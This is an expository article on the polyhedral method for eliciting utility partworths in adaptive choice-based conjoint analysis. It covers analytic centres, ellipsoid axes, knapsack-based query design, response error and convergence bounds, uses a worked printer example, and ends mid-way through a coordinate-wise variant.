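# The polyhedral method for eliciting utility parameters, and what happens when an earlier answer was wrong

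## What is being elicited, and what does one answer reveal?

The polyhedral method estimates how much a person values each feature of a product or other option. The person repeatedly picks a favourite from a small set of options. Each pick rules out some of the valuations the person might have held, and a computer uses the remaining ones to design the next set. Olivier Toubia, John Hauser, Duncan Simester and Ely Dahan developed the method for market research in the early 2000s, and operations researchers have since extended it to other decisions, such as choices between lotteries. The method never restores a valuation it has ruled out, so one mistaken pick can permanently exclude the person's true valuation. Much of the later research addresses this weakness.

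The respondent (called the "customer" or "decision maker" in some papers) is the person whose preferences the researcher wants to know. A profile describes an option by its level on each attribute, and a query is a request to choose the preferred profile from a set of two or more.

### Origins

The method belongs to conjoint analysis, a family of market research techniques for estimating how much people value separate features from their reactions to whole products. In the 1970s, respondents typically ranked or rated a small set of product descriptions, often on printed cards. In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents instead pick one product, which is closer to what people do in shops. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, give an example from the redesign of Polaroid's I-Zone camera. Respondents saw several cameras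 that differed in price, styling covers, picture quality and other features, and clicked on the one they would buy or on a "none of these" option.

Researchers were putting linear constraints on preferences long before the polyhedral method. In *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, Srinivasan and Shocker (1973) modelled a person as having an ideal product and preferring products closer to it, with some attributes counting for more than others in the distance. They estimated the ideal product and the attribute weights from paired comparisons, using linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. They minimised a measure of how badly the model fitted the comparisons, so a comparison that clashed with the others made the fit worse but did not make the problem unsolvable. They found that the technique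 still performed satisfactorily when about 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong.

Earlier studies used a fixed set of products. By the early 2000s computers were fast enough to choose each comparison based on the answers so far, and more than one group tried this. Iyengar and Lee, in *Method of ranking items using efficient queries*, an IBM patent application from 2002, describe a system in which a shopper picks the better of two real items and each pick rules out the attribute weights inconsistent with it. Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, tested a similar idea on 330 people, each of whom received $100 and could spend part of it on one of five new laptop bags. The researchers compared their predictions with the bags people chose, and the results favoured polyhedral question design. That first version asked respondents how strongly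 they preferred one profile to another. The 2004 paper asked only which profile they would choose, and later papers usually build on it.

### Linear utility and partworths

A utility function gives every profile a score, and the respondent prefers the profile with the higher score. The polyhedral method uses a linear one:

u(x) = v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_N x_N

Here x is the list of the profile's levels on N attributes, and v is a list of N numbers, called partworths, that the researcher does not know. The partworth v₁ is how much utility rises when the first attribute goes up by one unit. Attributes such as camera colour are not numerical, so researchers give each level its own coordinate, equal to 1 if the product has that level and 0 otherwise. The partworth for that coordinate is then the value of having that level.

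The linear form assumes that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another, and that each attribute's contribution to utility does not depend on the rest of the product. It does not fit someone who cares about picture quality only in expensive cameras, unless the researcher adds a term for the combination of picture quality and price.

Even if the assumption holds, choices cannot fully determine the partworths. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter on the theory of such choices, lists two changes to utility that don't affect what people choose: adding the same constant to every option's utility, and multiplying every utility by the same positive number. The first lets researchers choose where to put zero, and Toubia and colleagues (2004) use it to set the partworth of the least-preferred level to zero. The second leaves the scale undetermined, so no number of error-free choices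 could distinguish partworths of (5, 3, 2) from (50, 30, 20) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Researchers deal with this with a normalisation, a rule that selects one list of partworths from each such family. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, require the partworths to sum to one. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, require them to be non-negative and to sum to 100, a total they note is arbitrary. Either rule also reduces the dimension by one, because the last partworth is the total minus the sum of the others. With three attributes, the researcher has only two unknowns to find.

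Partworths that are non-negative and sum to one are called weights. Non-negativity keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so the search starts from a bounded region, but it requires the researcher to know which direction of each attribute the respondent prefers. For some attributes this is obvious (nearly everyone prefers to pay less). For others the researcher has to ask. In their application, Toubia and colleagues (2004) began with warm-up questions to identify each respondent's least-preferred level of every feature. Wei and colleagues allow negative partworths. If a respondent's partworths add up to a negative number, dividing by the total to make them sum to one reverses every preference, so the researcher must code the attributes to make the total positive.

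### From a choice to an inequality

Suppose the respondent chooses profile x over profile y. If the choice reflects their utility function, then v·x is at least as large as v·y. Moving everything to one side gives

v·(x − y) ≥ 0

The researcher designed x and y and therefore knows them, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown partworths. A respondent who is indifferent between the two profiles has partworths for which v·(x − y) = 0. All such partworths form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two unknowns and a plane when there are three. The hyperplane splits the space of possible partworths into two half-spaces, and the answer shows which one contains the respondent's partworths.

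Only the difference x − y enters the inequality, so queries that look very different can be mathematically identical. Wei and colleagues give the example of a choice between (3, 2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 1, 1), which produces the same hyperplane as a choice between (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The simpler pair makes the utilities easier to calculate, but they suspect that respondents might find it harder to choose between two products with no non-zero attribute in common. They also note that a realistic pair may involve awkward numbers. These differences may well affect how a respondent answers, and the more confusing the pair, the less safe it is to treat the answer as a fact about v.

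A choice among J profiles gives J − 1 inequalities, because the respondent prefers the chosen profile to each of the others. For example, picking one camera out of four gives three inequalities. The choice doesn't show how the respondent would rank the three cameras they passed over.

The feasible region is the set of partworths that satisfy every inequality so far and any constraints the researcher imposed at the start. Those starting constraints can include more than the normalisation. If picture quality comes in low, medium and high, for example, the researcher can require the partworth of "high" to be at least that of "medium" before asking anything. The region is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which is a polyhedron, hence the method's name. It has flat faces. It also has no dents or holes, because if two lists of partworths both satisfy a linear inequality, so does every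 mixture of the two, and the straight line between them stays inside the region.

Each new answer cuts the feasible region with a hyperplane and removes the part that contradicts the answer, so the new region always lies inside the old one.

### The first cut of a triangle

Iyengar and Lee use printers as an illustration. Suppose a printer buyer cares about speed, resolution and cheapness, each scored so that more is better. The weights on these attributes, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are non-negative and sum to one. Because w₃ = 1 − w₁ − w₂, a flat drawing with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis can show every possible set of weights.

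The possible weights on speed and resolution fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A buyer at (1, 0) cares only about speed, and a buyer at (0, 1) only about resolution. A buyer at (0, 0) gives no weight to either, and so cares only about price. Every other point in the triangle represents a mix of these priorities. The triangle's area is 1/2.

The buyer now chooses between two printers at the same price, a faster one with scores (3, 2, 1) and a sharper one with scores (2, 3, 1). The attribute difference is (1, −1, 0), so a preference for the faster printer means w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. In other words, speed matters to this buyer at least as much as resolution. The boundary is the line w₁ = w₂, which runs from the corner (0, 0) to the midpoint of the opposite side at (1/2, 1/2). It cuts the triangle into two pieces of area 1/4 each, so either answer rules out half of the triangle.

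Take a buyer whose true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The faster printer scores 2.3 and the sharper one 2.1, so the buyer picks the faster one, and the feasible region becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The researcher now knows that the weight on resolution is at most 1/2. The weights on speed and cheapness could each still be anything from 0 to 1, although some combinations are ruled out. A buyer with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), who hardly cares about resolution, would have given the same answer. To tell these two buyers apart, the researcher has to choose a next query that cuts the region in another direction.

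### Choices and strengths of preference

Each query yields more information if the respondent states how much they prefer one profile to the other. Market researchers call this a metric paired comparison. The answer gives an equality, v·(x − y) = s, where s is the reported strength of preference.

An equality removes far more than half of the region. If the printer buyer could report a preference of 0.2 for the faster printer, on the same scale as the weights, the triangle would shrink to the line segment from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). A second report, that resolution outweighs cheapness by 0.1, would reduce the segment to the point (0.5, 0.3), which with w₃ = 0.2 gives the correct weights. Two perfect reports therefore determine two unknowns, whereas a choice does not reduce the number of dimensions of the region.

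People do not report strengths perfectly. If the same buyer then says that speed outweighs cheapness by 0.35, when the first two reports imply 0.3, no weights fit all three statements and the feasible region is empty. Toubia and colleagues (2004) observe that this always happens in the strength-of-preference version after enough questions, and the algorithm must then select queries another way. In the choice version the region never becomes empty, because the designer aims every hyperplane through the current region, so each possible answer keeps part of it. Small misjudgements also matter less with choices, since a buyer who slightly overrates the faster printer still picks it. Supporters of choice-based conjoint analysis argue that choosing is a more natural task and gives more accurate data. But a researcher can tell from an empty region that some answer was off, and gets no such warning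 from a sequence of choices under the polyhedral method.

### Response error

Everything so far relies on the respondent choosing the profile with the higher v·x. Wei and colleagues formally assume that the respondent has a unique true utility function and always answers according to it, and that the researcher always records the answer correctly. Toubia, Hauser and Simester built the 2004 algorithm on the same assumption, but they expected real questionnaires to violate it. They suggested that researchers could re-estimate the partworths afterwards with a statistical method that allows for error.

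*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) models a respondent's utility for a profile as v·x plus a random shock, which varies from one profile and occasion to another. The respondent picks the profile with the higher total. A response error occurs when the shocks reverse the order, so that the respondent picks the profile with the lower v·x. Such an error could come from a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention, but also from a sincere preference for the chosen printer, based on something the linear function leaves out.

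If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of each answer has a simple form, the logit model:

P(respondent chooses x over y) = exp(v·x) / (exp(v·x) + exp(v·y))

The probability depends only on the utility difference v·(x − y). It is 50 percent at a difference of 0, and about 73 percent at 1, 88 percent at 2 and 98 percent at 4. Errors are therefore common when the two profiles have similar utility and become rarer as the difference grows.

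The logit model also gives a meaning to the scale of the partworths, which the normalisation threw away. Two buyers with partworths (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (5, 3, 2) sit at the same point in the triangle. Faced with the two printers, the first has a utility difference of 0.2 and picks the wrong one about 45 percent of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The second has a difference of 2 and errs about 12 percent of the time. (Multiplying all utilities by ten leaves behaviour unchanged only if the shocks grow tenfold as well, and here they stay the same size.)

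Toubia and colleagues (2004) treat the size of the partworths as a measure of how accurately people respond. In their simulations, the average partworths of a feature's levels ran from −0.5 to 0.5 in the low-accuracy condition and from −3 to 3 in the high-accuracy one, a range they took from a commercial study of software buyers. If two profiles differ only in that one has the best level of a feature and the other has the worst, the logit formula gives an average respondent an error rate of 27 percent in the low-accuracy condition and about 0.25 percent in the high-accuracy one.

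Toubia and colleagues (2007) include the shocks in the inequality, so a choice of x over y shows only that v·(x − y) plus the difference between the two shocks is at least zero. The original polyhedral method in effect sets that difference to zero. In the logit model, this is the limiting case of very large partworths, where the probability of a correct answer approaches 100 percent unless the respondent is indifferent between the two options. The method therefore treats every answer as error-free, even when the respondent has almost no preference between two printers.

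## How is the next query chosen?

After each answer, the computer must choose the next query from the current feasible region without a noticeable delay. Ideally it would plan the whole remaining questionnaire, but with many partworths that is a very hard optimisation problem, so Toubia and colleagues (2004) looked only one query ahead. They named four criteria for a good query and built a fast procedure that approximately meets them.

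### The four criteria

Neither profile should dominate the other. If one printer is faster, sharper and cheaper, the buyer will choose it whatever their weights are, so the choice adds no information.

The cut should also cross the feasible region. In the printer example, the buyer has already shown that w₁ ≥ w₂. Suppose the researcher now offers printers with scores (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Neither dominates the other, but the buyer prefers the first whenever 2w₁ ≥ w₂, which holds everywhere in the region. The answer adds no information if the buyer never makes mistakes, but it could expose an earlier mistake if the buyer sometimes does.

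Choice balance means that every answer should be about equally likely, given what the researcher knows so far. To see why this helps, suppose that every point in the region is equally likely to be the true one. The probability of an answer is then the fraction of the region that it keeps. If one answer keeps a fraction π and the other keeps 1 − π, the expected fraction left after the query is

π² + (1 − π)²

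The expected fraction of the region that remains is smallest at π = 1/2, where it is one half. A "sliver" cut that divides the region into 10 percent and 90 percent leaves 82 percent on average, because the answer has only a 10 percent chance of ruling out the larger part. The answer to a halving query provides one bit of information, and the answer to the sliver query provides about 0.47 bits.

Standard statistical theory also supports balanced queries. When researchers fit a logit model to choices between two profiles, each query contributes to the precision of the estimates in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is now the probability of choosing the first profile. This product is also largest at π = 1/2. But Toubia and colleagues (2007) note that under the logit model the most informative query is close to balanced, not perfectly balanced.

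Many cuts halve a region, but some are more useful than others. After the first answer, the printer buyer's region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The vertical line w₁ = 1/2 halves it, as does the line w₁ = 3w₂, which runs from (0, 0) to the midpoint of the opposite side. The triangle's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its points, is 1, the length of the bottom edge. The vertical cut reduces the diameter to about 0.71 whichever way the buyer answers. The other cut leaves it at 1 if the buyer's answer selects the piece containing the entire bottom edge. The researcher then still knows only that the weight on speed is between 0 and 1, even though the area has halved.

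The fourth criterion is that the region should be reasonably symmetric after the answer. The designer achieves this by cutting across the region's longest axis, because a cut along that axis adds precision where the researcher already has it and produces long, thin regions. Toubia and colleagues (2007) describe the aim as minimising the largest remaining uncertainty about any combination of partworths.

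A cut through the middle of the region automatically satisfies the first two criteria, so the designer only has to manage balance and symmetry. These can conflict, because the designer can only offer products that could exist, and the pair that divides the region most evenly may divide it in an unhelpful direction. The 2004 paper gives no rule for trading one against the other. Sauré and Vielma note that later researchers often favoured one of the two. Bertsimas and O'Hair, for example, went through the possible pairs and picked the one whose hyperplane passed closest to the centre of the region, regardless of its direction.

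### The analytic centre

To cut through the middle, the computer needs a definition of the middle that it can calculate quickly. Write the feasible region as a list of m inequalities, aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ, where v is the list of partworths and the researcher knows every aᵢ and bᵢ. The difference bᵢ − aᵢ·v is the slack in inequality i. It is zero on the boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The analytic centre is the point v that solves

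maximise log(b₁ − a₁·v) + log(b₂ − a₂·v) + … + log(b_m − a_m·v)

Maximizing the sum of the logarithms also maximizes the product of the slacks, so this is the point with the largest product of distances to the bounding hyperplanes. Near any boundary, one of the logarithms falls towards minus infinity and outweighs the rest, so the maximum is always strictly inside the region. This is why the function is called a log barrier. It is also concave, so a bounded region with an interior has exactly one such point, and a hill-climbing algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

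Toubia and colleagues (2004) first solve a linear program to find any point inside the region. They then repeatedly replace the objective with a quadratic approximation and move towards the approximation's maximum, stopping when the moves become negligible. This is a form of Newton's method. The middle could also be defined as the centre of the largest ball or ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Boyd and Vandenberghe say in *Geometric problems*, lecture slides on convex optimisation, that the analytic centre is easier to compute than either of these centres.

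In the printer example, the inequalities w₂ ≥ 0, w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and w₃ ≥ 0 describe the region, where w₃ = 1 − w₁ − w₂ is the weight on cheapness. The analytic centre maximises the product w₂ × (w₁ − w₂) × w₃, which gives w = (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), with slacks of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. For a triangle described by its three sides, the analytic centre is always the centroid, the point at which a cardboard cut-out would balance. Any straight line through the centroid of a triangle leaves at least four-ninths of the area on each side, so a cut through the centre here divides the region fairly evenly.

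Before the first query, the list of inequalities also included w₁ ≥ 0. It is now redundant, because w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₂ ≥ 0 together imply it, and deleting it would not change the triangle. But if it stays on the list, the barrier has a fourth term, log w₁, which moves the analytic centre to the right, to approximately (0.592, 0.158, 0.250). A vertical line through this point has only a third of the triangle's area on its right.

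The analytic centre depends on the inequalities used to describe the region, as well as on the region itself. As Boyd and Vandenberghe note, two lists of inequalities can describe the same set and have different analytic centres. This matters for the polyhedral method because each answer adds inequalities, and later ones often make earlier ones redundant. In the 2004 formulation, each partworth is a non-negative variable with its own term in the barrier, so w₁ ≥ 0 would stay on the list even if later answers made it redundant. The more redundant inequalities there are on one side of the region, the further the centre moves away from that side, and the less even the cuts become.

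### Sonnevend's ellipsoid

The longest axis could be defined as the longest line segment inside the region. Its two ends are always corners, so finding it means listing the corners and comparing the distances between them. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of partworths, and a cube in 20 dimensions has more than a million. Toubia and colleagues (2004) note that finding the longest segment is computationally intractable in high dimensions and would lead to long waits between queries. They also doubt that this segment is quite what the symmetry criterion requires.

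They use an ellipsoid as a substitute, based on theorems by the mathematician György Sonnevend. With c as the analytic centre, define the matrix

H = Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ / (bᵢ − aᵢ·c)²

Each inequality adds one term to the sum, and the term is large when the centre is close to that boundary. The points v that satisfy

(v − c)ᵀ H (v − c) ≤ 1

form an ellipsoid around the centre, narrow in directions where a boundary is near and long in directions where there is room. It always lies inside the feasible region. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with m(m − 1) enlarges the ellipsoid, without changing its shape, until it contains the whole region.

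The method only needs the direction of the longest axis, so either ellipsoid will do. Wei and colleagues describe the method with the outer ellipsoid. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to choices between lotteries, uses the inner one. The longest axis points along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, which a computer finds almost instantly. H takes little extra computation because it is the matrix of second derivatives already used in Newton's method, with the sign reversed.

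For the printer buyer's triangle, described by its three sides, H has 18 and 54 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smaller number is for the horizontal direction, so the ellipse's longest axis is horizontal, and the ellipse is about 1.7 times as wide as it is tall. The triangle's longest segment, its bottom edge, is also horizontal. Here the outer ellipse passes through all three corners of the triangle.

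The guaranteed fit becomes looser as the number of inequalities, m, grows. The outer ellipsoid is √(m(m − 1)) times as large as the inner one, a factor of 2.4 for three inequalities and about 29 for thirty. With thirty, the guarantee puts only loose limits on the region's true proportions, although the ellipsoid may still be a good guide in practice.

The longest axis also depends on the choice of coordinates. Before the first query, the possible weights form an equilateral triangle if all three weights serve as coordinates, so the ellipse is a circle and has no longest axis. In the flat drawing with only w₁ and w₂, the same triangle is right-angled and the ellipse is stretched parallel to the sloping side. Cutting across the ellipse's longest axis then gives the line w₁ = w₂, which was the first cut. Toubia and colleagues (2004) chose an axis at random for the first query of their simulated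 questionnaires, where the region was symmetric.

The ellipsoid can also help remove redundant inequalities. Boyd's lecture slides on a related optimisation algorithm, *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method*, give a quick test. If an inequality's hyperplane lies outside an ellipsoid that contains the region, the researcher can drop that inequality without changing the region. The test can miss some redundant inequalities. In the printer example, it would miss w₁ ≥ 0, because the line w₁ = 0 touches the triangle at the corner (0, 0) and so meets every ellipse that contains the triangle. Solving a small linear program for each inequality would catch it, but would require more computation between queries.

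### From the axis to real profiles

The computer now moves from the centre along the longest axis, in both directions, until it reaches the boundary. In the printer example, it stops at p = (5/6, 1/6, 0) on the right and q = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) on the left. These points can be thought of as two imaginary buyers who would have given the same answer as the real buyer so far. Buyer p cares mostly about speed and not at all about price, while buyer q cares mostly about price.

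The respondent has to choose between products, not lists of weights, so the computer finds a product that suits each imaginary buyer. If it simply looked for the best printer, both would get the same one, with the top level of every feature. The procedure therefore gives each of them a limited budget M and charges for features according to the partworths at the analytic centre c:

- x maximises p·x subject to c·x ≤ M
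- y maximises q·y subject to c·y ≤ M

Both profiles must be products the researcher is willing to show. If each feature is either present or absent, each line is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Features are the items, the imaginary buyer's partworths are their values, and the centre's partworths are their weights. Knapsack problems can be solved quickly, and Toubia and colleagues (2004) use dynamic programming. For a feature with several levels, they require each product to have exactly one level.

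The budget keeps the cut close to the centre. Both imaginary buyers want to spend as much as they can, so c·x and c·y are both close to M, and c·(x − y) is close to zero. A respondent with partworths c would therefore be nearly indifferent between x and y, so the separating hyperplane passes near c. The cut also crosses the region, provided that p and q are not both indifferent. Since p could have afforded y but chose x, p·x is at least p·y, and likewise q·y is at least q·x. The two ends of the axis are therefore on opposite sides of the cut.

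Suppose that each printer is either fast or slow, sharp or ordinary in print quality, and cheap or expensive. At the centre (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), speed has a weight of 1/2, resolution 1/6 and cheapness 1/3, and a budget of 1/2 limits the total weight of the features a printer can have. Under the weights at p, the best printer within this budget has speed alone, for a value of 5/6. Under the weights at q, speed is worth only 1/6, while resolution and cheapness together are worth 5/6, so the best printer has those two features. The next query is therefore a choice between a fast, expensive printer with ordinary print quality and a slow, cheap printer with sharp print.

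The real buyer should pick the fast printer if w₁ ≥ w₂ + w₃. Because the weights sum to one, this is the same as w₁ ≥ 1/2. The cut, a vertical line through the centre, divides the triangle into two pieces of area 1/8 each. After two queries, the remaining area is a quarter of the original 1/2.

A buyer with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and one with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gave the same answer to the first query. The first buyer now clearly prefers the fast printer, which leaves the triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The second buyer's weights lie exactly on the cut, with a utility of 0.5 for each printer, so neither choice would be a mistake and the weights remain on the edge of the region either way. Toubia and colleagues (2004) expect true indifference to be rare, because the profiles have equal utility only along the cut. Near-indifference, where response errors are most likely,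 is more common. Toubia and colleagues reported no sign that balanced queries tired respondents in their application.

The budget of 1/2 was a convenient choice. Other budgets give different pairs of printers, and the cuts are worse:

| Budget M | Printer for p | Printer for q | Cut | Share of the region on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | Same as for q | Same as for p | None | – |
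| 1/3 to just under 1/2 | Sharp only | Cheap only | w₂ = w₃ | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 1/2 to just under 2/3 | Fast only | Sharp and cheap | w₁ = w₂ + w₃ | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2/3 to just under 5/6 | Fast and sharp | Sharp and cheap | w₁ = w₃ | 2/3 and 1/3 |

In the second and fourth rows, one of the imaginary buyers cannot spend the whole budget, because no combination of features costs the right amount. The cut then misses the centre and is no longer perpendicular to the longest axis. If a buyer picks the cheap printer from the pair in the second row, two-thirds of the region remains, including its whole bottom edge, and the diameter stays at 1.

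Wei and colleagues raise the same objection to the method in general. The algorithm starts from an ideal cut, perpendicular to the longest axis, but the query comes from two separate optimisation problems, which do not ensure that the difference between the two profiles lines up with the axis. Successive cuts can even be nearly parallel. This is one reason they think the method has no guaranteed rate of convergence.

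In their implementation, Toubia and colleagues (2004) scale the partworths to sum to 100 and draw M at random between 0 and 50. If any of the resulting profiles are identical, they draw again, up to 30 times. If some are still identical, they show the respondent only the distinct ones, or end the questionnaire if there are no distinct profiles to compare. They suggest that the region is probably small enough for practical purposes by then. On the scale of the printer weights, M ranges from 0 to 1/2, which in this example would almost always produce the uneven cut in the second row.

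The example exaggerates the problem, since three yes-or-no features allow only eight printers. In an application to executive education, the same researchers described programmes by two features with four levels each and six with three levels each, which allows 11,664 programmes. With that many, it is much easier to find two that each cost almost exactly M.

### Four profiles at a time

Respondents in the executive education study saw four programmes at a time. To design each query, the computer uses the two longest axes of the ellipsoid, which meet the boundary at four points. It treats each point as an imaginary respondent and solves a knapsack problem for it. In general, a query with J profiles requires J/2 axes, rounded up if J is odd. In that case, the computer uses only one end of the last axis, chosen at random.

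Four profiles form six pairs, each with its own hyperplane. All six hyperplanes pass close to the analytic centre because the four imaginary respondents have the same budget and price list. The hyperplanes divide the region into four wedges, one for each possible answer. The three hyperplanes that involve the chosen profile bound its wedge, although sometimes one of them is redundant. Toubia and colleagues (2004) describe the wedges as approximately equal in size. If they were exactly equal, each answer would leave a quarter of the region, whereas a choice between two profiles leaves half.

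The researchers tested whether these queries were balanced using data from 354 respondents, who each made 12 choices. After i answers, they used the analytic centre to predict all 12 choices. The centre should predict the first i correctly, because it lies inside the region that those answers define. If the later queries are balanced, each of the four programmes is equally likely to be chosen, so the centre should predict a quarter of the remaining choices correctly. After four answers, for example, the expected score is 4 + 8/4 = 6 out of 12. The observed scores fit this pattern with an adjusted R² of 0.997.

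That is good evidence of choice balance only if respondents answered carefully. Random clicking would give the same result, because the centre would still fit all of the earlier clicks and correctly predict a quarter of the later ones.

Some questionnaires also let respondents reject every product on offer. Toubia and colleagues (2004) turn such a rejection into inequalities by assuming that each rejected product is worth less to the respondent than the products they chose in other queries. The next query is then designed the same way as before. Toubia and colleagues did not test this version.

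### The analytic centre as an estimate

At the end of the questionnaire the researcher has a region of possible partworths, but usually needs one set of values, for example to predict which of two products a person would buy. The analytic centre of the region can serve as this estimate, and the computer already calculates it to design each query. Toubia and colleagues used it this way in the 2003 version of the method, and the 2004 version does the same. Zhang and colleagues use the centre of their own region as a nominal estimate of a person's utility function when they search for good decisions under uncertainty.

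After one answer, the estimate for the printer buyer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). For the buyer whose true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this is exactly right about speed but wrongly puts cheapness ahead of resolution. This buyer is indifferent in the second query. If they pick the fast printer, the centre of the new region, after redundant inequalities are removed, is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is slightly further from the true weights than the previous estimate. An error-free answer always shrinks the region while keeping the true weights inside it, but it does not always bring the centre closer to them. For the buyer with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the same answer improves the estimate considerably.

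There are two statistical arguments for using the analytic centre. Toubia and colleagues (2004) note that it is the most likely point if the probability of each feasible point is proportional to its distance from the boundary, measured as the geometric mean of the distances to all the hyperplanes. Toubia and colleagues (2007) instead assume a uniform distribution over the initial polyhedron. If respondents make no errors, each answer removes part of that distribution, and the posterior is uniform over what remains. The natural estimate is then the average of the remaining region, which is its centroid, and the analytic centre is a quick approximation to it. In the printer example, the centroid and the analytic centre coincide only if the researcher drops the redundant inequality.

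The main alternative to the analytic centre is hierarchical Bayes, a statistical technique that uses the answers of all respondents to improve the estimate for each one. The analytic centre uses only one person's answers, so it is available as soon as that person finishes, but it cannot take into account what is typical in the population.

The two kinds of estimate also differ in how closely they fit past answers. In the executive education study, hierarchical Bayes estimates reproduced 94 percent of respondents' choices, and the analytic centre reproduced 100 percent. The centre always fits every answer, including any given by mistake, because it lies inside the feasible region.

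## How fast does the region shrink, and when can the queries stop?

If the respondent never makes a mistake, the true partworths always stay inside the feasible region. The number of queries needed then depends on how the researcher measures the region's size and what they want the answers for.

### Volume and diameter

Volume (or area, with two unknowns) measures how many of the original possibilities remain. The diameter, which is the distance between the region's two furthest points, limits the error of the estimate because both the estimate and the true partworths lie in the region.

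The area can shrink much faster than the diameter. A square with sides of length 1 has a diameter of about 1.41. Ten vertical cuts, each through the middle of what is left, turn it into a strip 1 tall and about 0.001 wide. The area has fallen by 99.9 percent, but the diameter is still slightly more than 1. The researcher knows the first partworth to within a thousandth and has learned nothing about the second. If the cuts alternate between vertical and horizontal, ten of them leave a square with sides of 1/32, which has the same area as the strip but a diameter of only 0.044.

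No method can guarantee that a query with two possible answers will remove more than half of the region's volume. Shrinking a three-dimensional region to a tenth of its size in every direction means removing 99.9 percent of its volume, which takes ten queries if each one removes exactly half of what remains. With N attributes, and so N − 1 unknowns, the same shrinkage takes about 3.3 × (N − 1) such queries.

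*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit by counting. Respondents can say that two profiles are too close to call, so each query has three possible answers, and Q queries can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers. For an accuracy of ε, the method has to distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(N−1) sets of weights. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to (N − 1) × log(1/ε), however the researcher chooses them.

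### Cuts through the centroid

Real cuts rarely halve a region exactly. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved a bound on how uneven they can be if they pass through the centroid. In n dimensions, each side of the cut contains at least

(n / (n + 1))ⁿ

of the volume of any convex region. This is 1/2 in one dimension, 4/9 in two and about 0.42 in three. As *Centroids and equilibrium points of convex bodies* (2024) notes, there is also a simple bound for every dimension, because the fraction never falls as low as 1/e, or about 0.368. Every answer therefore removes more than 36 percent of the volume, and twenty answers leave at most about 0.01 percent of it.

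The worst cases are cones, such as a triangle cut parallel to one side. *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) cites a proof that any region that nearly reaches the bound must be nearly cone-shaped.

The polyhedral method cuts near the analytic centre, which can be some distance from the centroid, so Grünbaum's bound does not directly apply to it. *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality* (Letwin and Yaskin, 2024) extends the bound to cuts that miss the centroid. But even cuts exactly through the centroid only guarantee that the region's volume becomes small. The region can still be long, like the thin strip, which was produced entirely by centroid cuts.

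Wei and colleagues give a second reason why the original method has no guaranteed rate of convergence, besides the mismatch that can leave successive cuts nearly parallel. The ellipsoid is centred on the region's analytic centre, and the method does not choose this point to be close to the region's most distant points. The ellipsoid's size therefore cannot be used to show that an upper bound on the region's diameter falls by a fixed proportion with each query.

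If the region is already a long strip, the researcher should make several nearly parallel cuts across it in a row. The original method searches for the longest axis each time, so it usually changes the direction of its cuts when it needs to, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it converges very well in practice. However, there is no proof that it always does.

Zilberstein and colleagues fix the mismatch by constructing both profiles around the analytic centre, so that the cut passes exactly through it in the planned direction. This still gives no advance limit on the number of queries, and they report that the diameter can stop shrinking when the researcher wants high accuracy. The researcher can only measure the region afterwards and see whether it is small enough. In the paper's simulations with six attributes and error-free answers, this method needed up to about 50 queries to reach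 the target, while randomly chosen queries had not reached it after 250.

### Cuts at right angles

Wei and colleagues propose an alternative, the coordinate-wise polyhedral method, which plans the cuts first and then builds queries to match them. It works in rounds of N − 1 queries. At the start of each round, the computer finds the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains the whole region. Its centre always lies inside the region and serves as the estimate of the partworths. The computer then picks N − 1 directions at right angles to each other and plans a cut through the centre perpendicular to each one. Any such set of directions will do, and one option is to begin with the longest axis of an ellipsoid around the region.

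Each planned cut has the form α·(v − c) = 0, where α is the direction, c is the centre of the ball and v lists the first N − 1 partworths. To produce this cut, the two profiles must differ by

- −α·c on the last attribute
- αᵢ − α·c on each other attribute i

All N differences contain the term −α·c. Because the partworths sum to one, these terms together add −α·c to the utility difference. The remaining terms add α·v. The utility difference is therefore α·(v − c), which is zero exactly on the planned cut.

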